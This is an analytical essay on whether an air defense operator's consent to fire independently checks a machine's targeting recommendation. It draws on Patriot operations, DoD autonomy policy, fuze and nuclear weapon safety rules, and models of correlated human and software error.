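# Is an operator's consent to fire an independent check on a machine's recommendation?

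## What is consent to fire, and what is it meant to prevent?

Consent to fire is the approval a person must give before a weapon engages a target its software has recommended. Air defense systems have worked this way for decades, and some newer armed drones do too. Sensors detect an object, software classifies it and recommends an attack, and an operator decides whether to approve it. People who argue that such a weapon is safe often count the approval as an independent safeguard that can keep the weapon from acting on the software's mistakes. The approval is independent only if the operator does not tend to make mistakes in the same cases as the software.

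Whether consent is an independent check depends largely on what the operator actually does and how much time they have to do it. Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army fielded in January 1984, is a well-documented case.

### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot engagement begins when the radar detects an object. The computer opens a track, a record of the object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. Radar aircraft and other outside sources can add information. The software uses the track to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Some of the evidence about whether the object is friendly comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

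In older systems, engineers wrote the classification rules by hand. One rule might label any track that dives fast toward the radar as an anti-radiation missile. In machine-learned classification, developers instead give a program many labeled examples, such as pictures of tanks and trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Both methods produce a recommendation, meaning the software's output that a target is hostile or that the crew should attack it.

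The crew sees the recommendation on a console, and the console's picture of the outside world comes from the same sensors that feed the software. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides for an MIT course, describes a color scheme of green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. An operator therefore sees the software's classification along with the evidence for it, or possibly before the evidence.

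Consent comes next, and two people share the work. A tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and a tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for human judgment, in which the officer verifies the track and its identity, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. These are rough figures from open sources. For comparison, the Al Samoud, one of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot faced in 2003, reached its target in three or four minutes.

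John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, gives the fullest account of what the human operators are meant to add. In the breakdown that accompanies *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the radar detects and classifies objects, while the operators bring in outside information and context and apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may fire. They can still abort the missile after launch.

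### Approving and vetoing

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers sometimes call these management by consent and management by exception. People debating autonomous weapons use "in the loop" and "on the loop" for much the same contrast.

The two modes can look alike to the operator, who has the same console, the same track and the same few seconds in both. They differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If an operator has watched a track for forty seconds, still cannot tell whether it is a friendly jet and so does nothing, the missile stays on the launcher in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. The same is true if the operator's headset breaks or attention lapses. A veto protects a friendly aircraft only if the operator notices the error, becomes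 sure enough to act and acts in time. The operator has to do less when consent is required, at least in principle, because an unsure operator can withhold it.

Semi-automatic mode is not always available, however. Hawley argues that decisions in a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too fast for people to take part directly. The Scud attacks of the 1991 Gulf War brought Patriot's automatic mode into combat use. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an antimissile system for nuclear war, in which commanders could tolerate a lot of risk. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where misclassification is more likely, and automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the outcome. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode at all.

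The hardware does not always determine which mode a weapon is in, either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop," but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each target. If that is right, consent to fire exists for these drones partly because a procedure requires it, and a commander could drop that procedure without rebuilding the weapon.

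An interlock is any device or rule that blocks a dangerous action until a stated condition is met. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and a Patriot launcher on standby cannot fire until someone returns it to ready status. Consent to fire is an interlock whose condition is a human act. The two-person rule, used for nuclear weapons, tightens the condition by requiring two authorized people to take part. Patriot's procedure is somewhat similar, since an officer decides and an assistant fires, but dividing a task between two people does not by itself produce two separate judgments of the target.

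### Three purposes

Officers, lawyers and engineers want consent for different reasons, and a crew can serve one of these purposes but not another. If an operator approves every recommendation within two seconds and never looks at anything else, how much is lost depends on what the approval was for.

Consent can serve to prevent unauthorized or accidental launches, such as those caused by a short circuit, a stray command or an intruder on the network. An operator who approves every recommendation serves this purpose nearly as well as a careful one, because a short circuit puts no recommendation on the screen to approve. The consent switch must still be independent of the fire-control computer, so that a fault in the computer cannot also close the switch. That independence depends on wiring and code, not on the operator's skill at telling aircraft apart.

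Consent also makes a person with the authority to use force legally and morally responsible for the decision to use it, and an investigator can later identify that person. An operator who approves every recommendation still bears this responsibility, and is arguably too easy to blame, since they could have checked and did not.

It seems unfair to blame an operator who had no real chance of knowing better. Hawley took roughly this view of a reprimand that an Army board recommended after one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, arguing that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. This is a good reason to require that operators have the time, information and training to find an error, but it doesn't show that responsibility requires independent judgment. An operator who has all three, neglects them and repeats every mistake the software makes is fully responsible,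 even though they are useless as a check.

The remaining purpose is to catch wrong identifications, and it is the only one that needs the person's errors to be independent of the machine's. If the software labels a friendly jet as a missile, or a bus as a troop carrier, the operator is supposed to notice. An operator who approves everything contributes nothing here, and neither does one who studies each track carefully but is fooled by whatever fooled the software. Consent serves this purpose only when the machine is wrong and the person is right, which is rare if the person tends to make the same errors as the machine.

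It is also the purpose most exposed to pressure. Bertuccelli points out that failing to fire at a real missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while firing at a friendly aircraft would probably kill fewer than ten people. A crew with those figures in mind has a reason to approve when in doubt, and a false alarm creates that doubt.

### What official policy requires

For roughly two decades, the governing standard for American air and missile defense was "positive human control." Hawley reports that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase and that it had little effect on how the military developed or operated these systems. Officials would say a system complied even if it had little more than a "warm body" at the controls. Someone who is merely present can decline to press the button and can be blamed afterward, but can't be relied on to catch a misidentified aircraft. In Hawley's experience,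 an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The main American rule today is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Just Security, this standard has no agreed definition, and American diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with circumstances.

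The directive does not require consent to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the earlier version, which never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 policy doesn't use it either. But consent can affect how the directive classifies a weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritize those targets, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review by three senior officials that the directive otherwise requires before development and again before fielding. An operator's approval can therefore help exempt a weapon program from this review, and the definition sets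 no standard for how often that operator must catch a wrong recommendation.

The directive does address mistaken identity. Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through realistic testing, and one stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive also calls for interfaces that support informed decisions about targets. But its specific interface requirements cover clear controls and feedback on the system's status, not separate evidence about the target. The causes of failure it lists include human error, faulty human-machine interaction and enemy decoys, each listed separately. A decoy that deceives the software, and through the display also deceives the operator, would fall under all three. The directive has no provision for that combination and does not require the operator's judgment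 to be independent of the machine's.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to go by. The memorandum stresses the chain of command and "controllability," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. That language suits the purposes of authority and responsibility, but it describes a role for the operator that is closer to a veto than to consent, and it also does not mention independent judgment.

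Congress has drafted more detailed rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on June 10. The draft repeats the "appropriate levels" wording and adds "ultimate human responsibility," along with means for operators to intervene. It would also require records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses. These last two provisions are the most relevant to wrong identifications, because without such records nobody can tell how often operators approve bad recommendations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House draft would require guidelines for AI that merely recommends an engagement, so a weapon program could not avoid them by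 leaving the final approval to a person.

The most prominent recent statement, and the loosest, came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this remark and a narrower one, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. This is the American account of the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A general who orders an air defense battery into automatic mode is involved in a military decision, and Bessent's narrower wording would not require anyone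 to approve the individual shots. His remarks concern who holds authority over force and do not address whether human consent is an independent check.

### The question in exact terms

For an object that a weapon should not attack, let *p* be the probability that the software wrongly recommends attacking it, and let *q* be the wrong-consent rate, the probability that the operator approves given that the recommendation is wrong. In semi-automatic mode, the probability that the weapon attacks the object on a wrong recommendation is *p* × *q*, whether or not the operator's errors are independent of the software's.

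The assumption enters when someone estimates the wrong-consent rate, *q*, using *h*, the rate at which the same operator would mistake such an object for a target without a recommendation. *q* can exceed *h* because the confusing radar return that misled the software may also mislead the person, and because the recommendation itself may persuade them. *q* can also be lower than *h* if the software fails in ways that people find obvious. Consent to fire is an independent check on a wrong recommendation when *q* is no greater than *h*. The question is whether that holds for real operators with real displays and, where it does not, how far *q* exceeds *h*.

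## When does weapon safety engineering count a safeguard as independent?

Weapon safety engineers treat two safeguards as independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. A designer who wants credit for two safeguards has to explain why one fault or accident won't defeat both. American rules for fuzes, nuclear weapons and military software each set out what that explanation requires. The rules mostly address accidents and broken equipment, not mistaken targets, but they show what a safeguard must do to count as independent elsewhere in a weapon.

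### Fuzes: two locks with different physical causes

A fuze controls when a munition's main charge goes off. It has to keep the charge from exploding in storage, on a truck or in the gun barrel, and then set it off at the target. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), written by an Army fuze engineer, traces the main rule to the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off by accident. Wartime designers began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm. An environment is a physical condition that the munition meets when it is fired. In an artillery shell, for example, one lock can open under the acceleration of firing and another under the shell's spin. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but does not spin thousands of times a minute, so the second lock stays closed.

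Both locks open together when a gun crew fires the shell, as they should. Independence matters in accidents, when whatever opens one lock should leave the other shut.

The current fuze standard is MIL-STD-1316F, published on August 18, 2017. According to Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, the draft of this edition called for at least two independent safety features, designed to minimize common-cause failures, which it defined as failures of two or more components due to a single cause, such as heat. The draft also allowed a fuze to arm only after it had sensed environments that occur during and after launch. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, reported in August that work on a revision G had started, and named artificial intelligence and unmanned munitions among the technologies now affecting the fuze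 standards.

*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) shows how strictly engineers read this last requirement. Lalbahadur describes a proposed arming environment with three parts: an intent-to-launch signal, the unplugging of the munition's cable one second later, and a message from the guidance computer that an accelerometer has sensed 10 g for eight seconds. He calls the proposal invalid and asks readers why. The possible answers are that the launch signal is an event, not an environment, that the unplugging is also an event, and that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. All three identify real weaknesses. A stray voltage can imitate a command, while eight seconds at 10 g is hard to produce without a rocket. A fuze that relies on the guidance computer's report of the acceleration will also accept a false report.

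Designers support their claims with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident. According to Redington, the standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze arms before launch. If an accident requires two independent faults, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. But under guidance from the Army's fuze safety board, analysts put the failure probability of software and microprocessors at close to 100 percent, then check whether the rest of the design still meets the limit.

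Applied to target identification, this convention would set *p*, the probability of a wrong recommendation, to 1. The chance of a wrong attack would then equal *q*, the wrong-consent rate, so all of the protection would have to come from the operator. Nobody could claim a one-in-a-million error rate for a person with under a minute to decide. That limit applies to fuzes, and a weapon that must fire quickly at real missiles could hardly meet it. But the method is still useful for showing how much of a safety claim depends on the operator alone.

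### Nuclear weapons: a signal that accidents rarely produce

The limits for nuclear weapons are tighter still. Before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. Designers meet these limits by combining safeguards. Brewer (2009) calculates in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* that two subsystems that each fail in one accident out of a thousand will both fail in one out of a million, provided they are independent. Each must still work if the other is damaged or bypassed.

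One of the main safeguards, the strong link, keeps energy away from the detonation system until the link receives the correct sequence of inputs (Brewer, *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, 2014). In a fire, a weak link fails first, permanently disabling the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong link. Neither link needs anyone to intervene during the accident. The Department of Defense requires nuclear weapons to meet their safety requirements in an accident with or without human intervention.

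Ordinary switches had not been good enough. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops these safety devices, counted 25 cases between 1961 and 1981 in which a Ready/Safe switch, used to interrupt the firing lines, operated inadvertently because of a malfunction or human error. If a switch needs only one input, anything that supplies that input can operate it, and a burning aircraft has many loose wires and stray voltages.

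Sandia's solution was the unique signal, which Spray and Cooper (1992) describe in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* as an unambiguous communication of a person's intent to detonate. A typical signal consists of 24 events, each of type A or B, which reach the strong link one at a time. Steel teeth inside the strong link encode the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong event locks it in a safe state.

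It would be natural to suppose that any 24-event pattern is equally good. If an accident produced As and Bs like tosses of a fair coin, it would hit any given pattern about once in 17 million tries. But damaged equipment does not behave like a fair coin. Suppose the pattern were 23 As followed by one B, and a fault produced As 23 times out of 24. The chance of a match would then be

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

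or about 1 in 64, more than 250,000 times higher.

Engineers cannot predict whether damaged wiring will produce more As or more Bs, so they choose a pattern that neither bias makes more likely. With 12 As and 12 Bs, a random fault is most likely to match the pattern when it produces A and B with equal probability, and any bias lowers the chance. Equal numbers are not enough, because a live wire swinging between two contacts could produce ABABAB without error. The pattern must also contain nearly equal numbers of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, have no more than four of the same event in a row, and have no regular rhythm. Spray and Cooper caution that their formula compares patterns and does not give the true probability of an accident.

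They also insist that what is "unknown and unknowable" about an accident is not necessarily random. Similarly, an operator who misjudges one aircraft in fifty may make most of those errors on the aircraft that confuse the software. The average error rate is then a poor guide to the wrong-consent rate, but an analyst could easily miss this by assuming that the errors are spread evenly over all aircraft.

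The pattern must also stay out of the weapon system until someone needs it. If the aircraft's electronics stored a copy, a single fault could send out the whole sequence. Spray and Cooper recommend keeping it on a separate component, such as a plug or card, that the operator inserts. The pattern protects against accidents and careless handling. It isn't usually secret, and other measures have to stop a determined intruder.

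On some consoles, the operator typed eight characters and a computer expanded them into a 47-event signal, a shortcut that the two engineers criticize. The computer already held much of the information the operator was supposed to supply. It also filtered out most of the wrong patterns, any of which would have locked the strong link. Eight such characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, compared with about 141 trillion possible sequences of 47 events.

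Consent to fire takes this shortcut much further. The software supplies the object, its position and its supposed identity, and the operator approves. That approval may be enough to show that the operator wants to fire, but it is almost no evidence of what the object is unless the operator has identified it separately.

### Intent is not identity

The unique signal shows that a person meant to use the weapon, but not that the person chose the right target. If an officer mistakes a friendly base for an enemy one and inserts the card, the strong link will open as designed.

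Nuclear weapons have a second kind of check. Spray and Cooper distinguish "intent" subsystems, in which a person enters the signal directly, from "trajectory" subsystems, in which conditions sensed during flight generate or release it. A bomb in a burning hangar is not in flight, so a trajectory subsystem should stay locked even if the intent signal has arrived. The two safeguards have different physical causes, but sensing a flight does not identify what the weapon will hit. Another presentation from Sandia National Laboratories describes intended use as human intent, the correct time and place, and compatible energy. Under that description, someone must have decided beforehand which place is correct.

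The numerical limits reflect the same division of labor, since they apply before the weapon receives its enabling signals. Once an authorized person has deliberately sent those signals, a detonation no longer counts as premature, even if the decision was wrong. Even the nuclear two-person rule exists mainly to prevent unauthorized acts, and does not require two people to identify a target separately.

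A conventional weapon can also launch when nobody intended to fire, or fire as intended but at the wrong target. (Both happened in one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, when an order to ready the launchers led to a launch that nobody had ordered.) A better consent switch, with a guarded cover, a key and a coded signal, makes unintended launches rarer, but not launches at the wrong target, because an operator who believes a friendly jet is hostile will lift the cover and turn the key.

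This is why an argument from nuclear practice can mislead. Human consent has long been a respected safeguard for nuclear weapons, but engineers there rely on people to supply intent, and people can hardly be wrong about whether they wish to fire. An air defense operator also has to identify a dot on a screen, and can get that wrong.

### Software: less control, less scrutiny

The general American standard for system safety is *MIL-STD-882E*. Its current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first change dated September 27. Nobody can estimate the reliability of software in the same way as that of hardware, as the software-testing company LDRA explains, quoting the standard. Developers therefore grade each software function by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be. The two grades give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines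 how much analysis and testing the function needs.

The table gives the five control categories in simplified form, with the index for a catastrophic hazard. Shooting down a friendly aircraft counts as catastrophic, since a single death is enough.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no opportunity for anyone or anything to detect a fault and intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
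| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazard | 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
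| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and informs no safety decisions | 5 | None specific to safety |

An air defense weapon in automatic mode belongs in category 1 or 2, depending on whether the operator has time to stop it. If the hazard is catastrophic, the index is 1 in both cases, so giving the operator a veto doesn't reduce the safety work required of the developer. Requiring consent can reduce it, because in semi-automatic mode the software issues a command that a person must complete, which is close to the wording of category 3. If the developer successfully argues for that category, the index changes from 1 to 2 and the developer no longer has to analyze the classification code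 for safety.

A bolder developer might claim category 4, but category 3 seems to fit better. The argument for category 4 is that the software only informs the operator and that, in semi-automatic mode, nobody has to act to prevent an accident, because the missile stays on its launcher if the operator does nothing. This follows the letter of the definition but ignores how the accident would happen, since the wrong recommendation prompts the operator to act. Information that decides whether a missile leaves the launcher is also critical by any ordinary meaning of the word, which points to category 3.

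A developer could easily overlook that Category 3 calls for redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. One operator's approval may protect against some hazards and not others. An operator with a separately wired switch is a reasonable safeguard against a stray launch command. If the hazard is a friendly aircraft that looks like a missile on radar, the operator counts only if the same radar data would not mislead them too. A developer who takes the lower grade for both hazards has assumed that the radar data would not mislead the operator. The category definitions give no maximum wrong-consent rate for testing that assumption.

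### Consent on a shared sensor picture

Fuze designers would first ask whether the two safeguards respond to different physical causes. For a misidentified aircraft, they mostly do not, because the software and the operator's display use the same radar return, much as a single drop might open both locks on a fuze. The operator's evidence is also secondhand, much like the acceleration report in Lalbahadur's quiz, because the computer that classified the track also draws it on the screen. A voice report from a pilot or an air traffic controller would be a different physical source, but it would help only if it were available and there were time to use it.

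The nuclear rules suggest a stricter test, which is whether the fault that a safeguard guards against can also produce the signal that releases the safeguard. A fire should almost never produce a valid unique signal. But a wrong recommendation routinely produces a request for consent, and that request goes to a person trained to approve attacks on hostile tracks, so the fault and the release signal are connected by design.

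Brewer proposes looking for such connections in a nuclear weapon by asking which parts of the system would need modification if the unique signal were changed. Any part that would need it must contain some information about the signal. A similar test for consent is to ask how often the operator's answer would change if the software's label changed from friendly to hostile while the aircraft and its radar return stayed the same. Some change is reasonable, since a decent classifier's label is evidence. But an operator whose answer nearly always follows the label is passing the recommendation along, even if they sincerely believe they are judging it.

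If a safety case lists the operator's consent as one barrier with one failure rate, it doesn't show how differently consent performs against accidental launches and wrong identifications.

### A person is not a switch

Defenders of consent can fairly object that these rules were written for hardware. A lock responds to a stimulus in the one way its designer intended, so two locks that need the same stimulus will open together. People interpret what they see, so an operator can remember that an airliner passes at this hour, notice that the supposed missile is too slow, or feel uneasy and wait. One radiologist can miss a tumor that another finds on the same X-ray. People may also cope with situations that no designer thought of, which are the situations Spray and Cooper worried about.

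I think this objection shows that an operator's consent can be independent even when the operator and the software share a picture. An operator who relies on the same sensor as the software need not make the same mistake.

Weapon safety engineering gives much less support to the claim that a developer may assume an operator is independent. Engineers can count a strong link as an independent safeguard because they can analyze it, test it and control its manufacture. Trials that measure how often operators approve wrong recommendations could justify counting an operator in a similar way, but being human is not enough without such trials.

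The nuclear engineers also considered human checks. Brewer warns that designers tend to overestimate how independent redundant human checks are, and argues that someone checking another person's work has a much higher error rate than the person who did it, because checkers do not expect to find many mistakes. The slides give no data for this, so it is better treated as an experienced engineer's judgment. But if it holds for operators checking software, the wrong-consent rate *q* would exceed *h*, the rate at which the same operators err without a recommendation. Brewer also describes overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe a second safeguard will protect them. A program office would be overcompensating if it accepted a less reliable classifier because "a human approves every shot."

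The flexibility that makes people valuable also makes their errors hard to predict. An operator may doubt a recommendation on a quiet afternoon and approve an identical one an hour after a missile has hit a nearby base. A fuze analyst would give a component this unpredictable a pessimistic failure rate and lower it only as test results came in. It seems right to treat consent the same way. It probably deserves some credit as a safeguard, but the amount must be based on evidence about operators, displays and time limits like those the weapon will actually have.

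## How much protection is left when human and machine err together?

In semi-automatic mode, a wrong attack takes both a wrong recommendation (event M) and the operator's approval of it (event H). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(M and H) = P(M) × P(H given M) = *p* × *q*,

where *p* is the probability of a wrong recommendation and *q* is the wrong-consent rate. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery and the software recommends attacking 100 of them, so *p* is 0.01. If the operators approve 30 of those 100 recommendations, *q* is 0.3 and the battery attacks 30 aircraft, or 0.003 of the total.

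The operators' error rate over all friendly aircraft, *h*, can't replace *q*, because the software labels 9,900 of every 10,000 friendly aircraft correctly, and good judgment about those aircraft stops no wrong recommendations. An instructor can measure *h* by showing operators a few thousand friendly tracks without recommendations and counting how many they call hostile. If they get 1 percent wrong, using *h* in place of *q* gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one aircraft in 10,000. But in the extreme case, the operators' 100 errors fall on exactly the 100 aircraft that the software mislabels, so they stop none of its wrong recommendations despite scoring 99 percent on the instructor's test.

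### What a modest correlation does

The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how far two kinds of error go together. It is zero for independent errors and positive for errors that tend to coincide. If the operators judge every aircraft and get a share *h* of them wrong, then

*p* × *q* = *p* × *h* + ρ × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × *h*(1 − *h*)].

The first term is the independent estimate and the second corrects it. With both error rates at 0.01, the square root is 0.0099, so a correlation of 0.3 gives

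0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0031.

The battery would attack about 31 aircraft in 10,000 instead of one. The operators would still prevent 69 of every 100 wrong attacks, which is well worth having, but they would prevent 99 if their errors were independent of the machine's. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, doubles the independent estimate, because that estimate is very small when errors are rare.

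The same correlation can describe very different operators. Suppose *h* is 0.1 instead of 0.01, while *p* stays at 0.01. A correlation of 0.3 then implies a wrong-consent rate, *q*, of about 0.996, so these operators approve almost every wrong recommendation. Their many errors on other aircraft keep the correlation low but do nothing to stop wrong recommendations. It is therefore safer to ask for *q* than for the correlation.

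### Borrowed formulas

Analysts of nuclear power plants faced a similar problem, because one mistake by a plant operator can make the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), written at Sandia, addresses this with THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method that has five levels of dependence. *N* is the probability that a person fails a task when the previous task has no influence on it, and each formula gives the probability of failure after the previous task has failed. The last column applies the formulas to the battery, with *p* at 0.01.

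| Dependence | Formula | Result for *N* = 0.01 | Wrong attacks per 10,000 friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

All the formulas above zero dependence have the form *d* + (1 − *d*) × *N*, with *d* equal to 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In effect, the first failure automatically causes the second with probability *d*, and otherwise the person fails at the usual rate, *N*. Training that reduces *N* therefore can't bring the probability of the second failure below *d*. At moderate dependence, cutting *N* tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, only lowers that probability from 0.151 to 0.144. When the two error rates are equal, *d* equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence.

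Swain and Guttmann made these formulas for successive human actions. To apply them to consent, the analyst has to treat the software's classification as the previous task and use *h* for *N*. The analyst must also assume that a machine's wrong label affects an operator much as an earlier human mistake would, and that one level of dependence suits every kind of target. These assumptions are not obviously true. Operators may defer to a console more than to a colleague, or distrust it after a week of false alarms.

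The choice of level is largely a matter of judgment too, and moving from low to high multiplies the predicted number of wrong attacks by more than eight. The formulas are open to revision even for human actions, and Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* sets out to revise them. For consent, the formulas seem most useful as a stress test. If a weapon meets its safety limit at low dependence but fails at moderate, its safety case relies on a degree of dependence that nobody has measured.

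Engineers working on redundant hardware, such as a pair of backup pumps, often use the beta-factor model instead. It divides each pump's failures into independent failures and common-cause failures, and β is the common-cause share. If each pump fails with probability *Q*, both fail with probability of about

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]².

With *Q* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or roughly 0.0011. That is about eleven times the independent estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the first term.

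A single β can describe two pumps of the same model, but an operator and a classifier are not alike. For consent, β would have to mean the share of wrong recommendations whose cause, such as a decoy or a corrupted track, also deceives the operator. The wrong-consent rate is then about β + (1 − β) × *h*, which has the same form as the THERP formulas. But the beta factor usually represents a condition that affects both safeguards, while a THERP level represents the influence of one act on the next, and an operator may be exposed to both.

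### Why separate checkers fail on the same cases

Neither model explains why checkers who never communicate should fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each result. Their main idea is that some inputs are harder than others. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

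P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the independent estimate. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs that two teams write in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than the independent estimate.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, but tails on one makes it more likely that the condition favors tails.

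The effect is much larger if a few cases are very hard. Suppose 99 percent of friendly aircraft are easy, and each of two checkers misjudges them with probability 0.001. The other 1 percent are hard, perhaps because of an odd flight path, and each checker misjudges those with probability 0.5. A checker's average error rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

so the independent estimate of joint failure is 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true probability is

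0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025,

about 70 times higher. Each checker is right 99.4 percent of the time. But when the first one errs, the aircraft is a hard one in about 83 percent of cases, so the second checker errs as well about 42 percent of the time.

In this example, neither the operator nor the software influences the other. An operator who sat in another room and never saw the software's label could still have a wrong-consent rate of 0.42, because the same aircraft are hard for both to identify.

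Adding checkers reduces errors slowly when the checkers tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed one distribution of difficulty across inputs, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen programs to get below one failure in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. These figures were illustrative, because almost no data on how difficulty varied existed at the time. On any input that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

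### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

The best-known test of independence used a small version of an air defense problem. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to signal the launch of an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several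 million.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed together. But program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it was worthless as a check on program 8, even though it was right in 99.9 percent of all cases. Program 8 failed in only 35 percent of program 20's failures, so the protection depended on which program was checking the other. The correlation between them,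 about 0.59, does not show either of these proportions. Other pairs were close to independent. Programs 6 and 22, for example, failed together 15 times, against about 11 expected by chance.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One of these faults occurred where the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. They made the same mistake in reasoning without copying from each other, and the specification did not cause it. An operator and a classification engineer might similarly both forget that a friendly jet sometimes dives.

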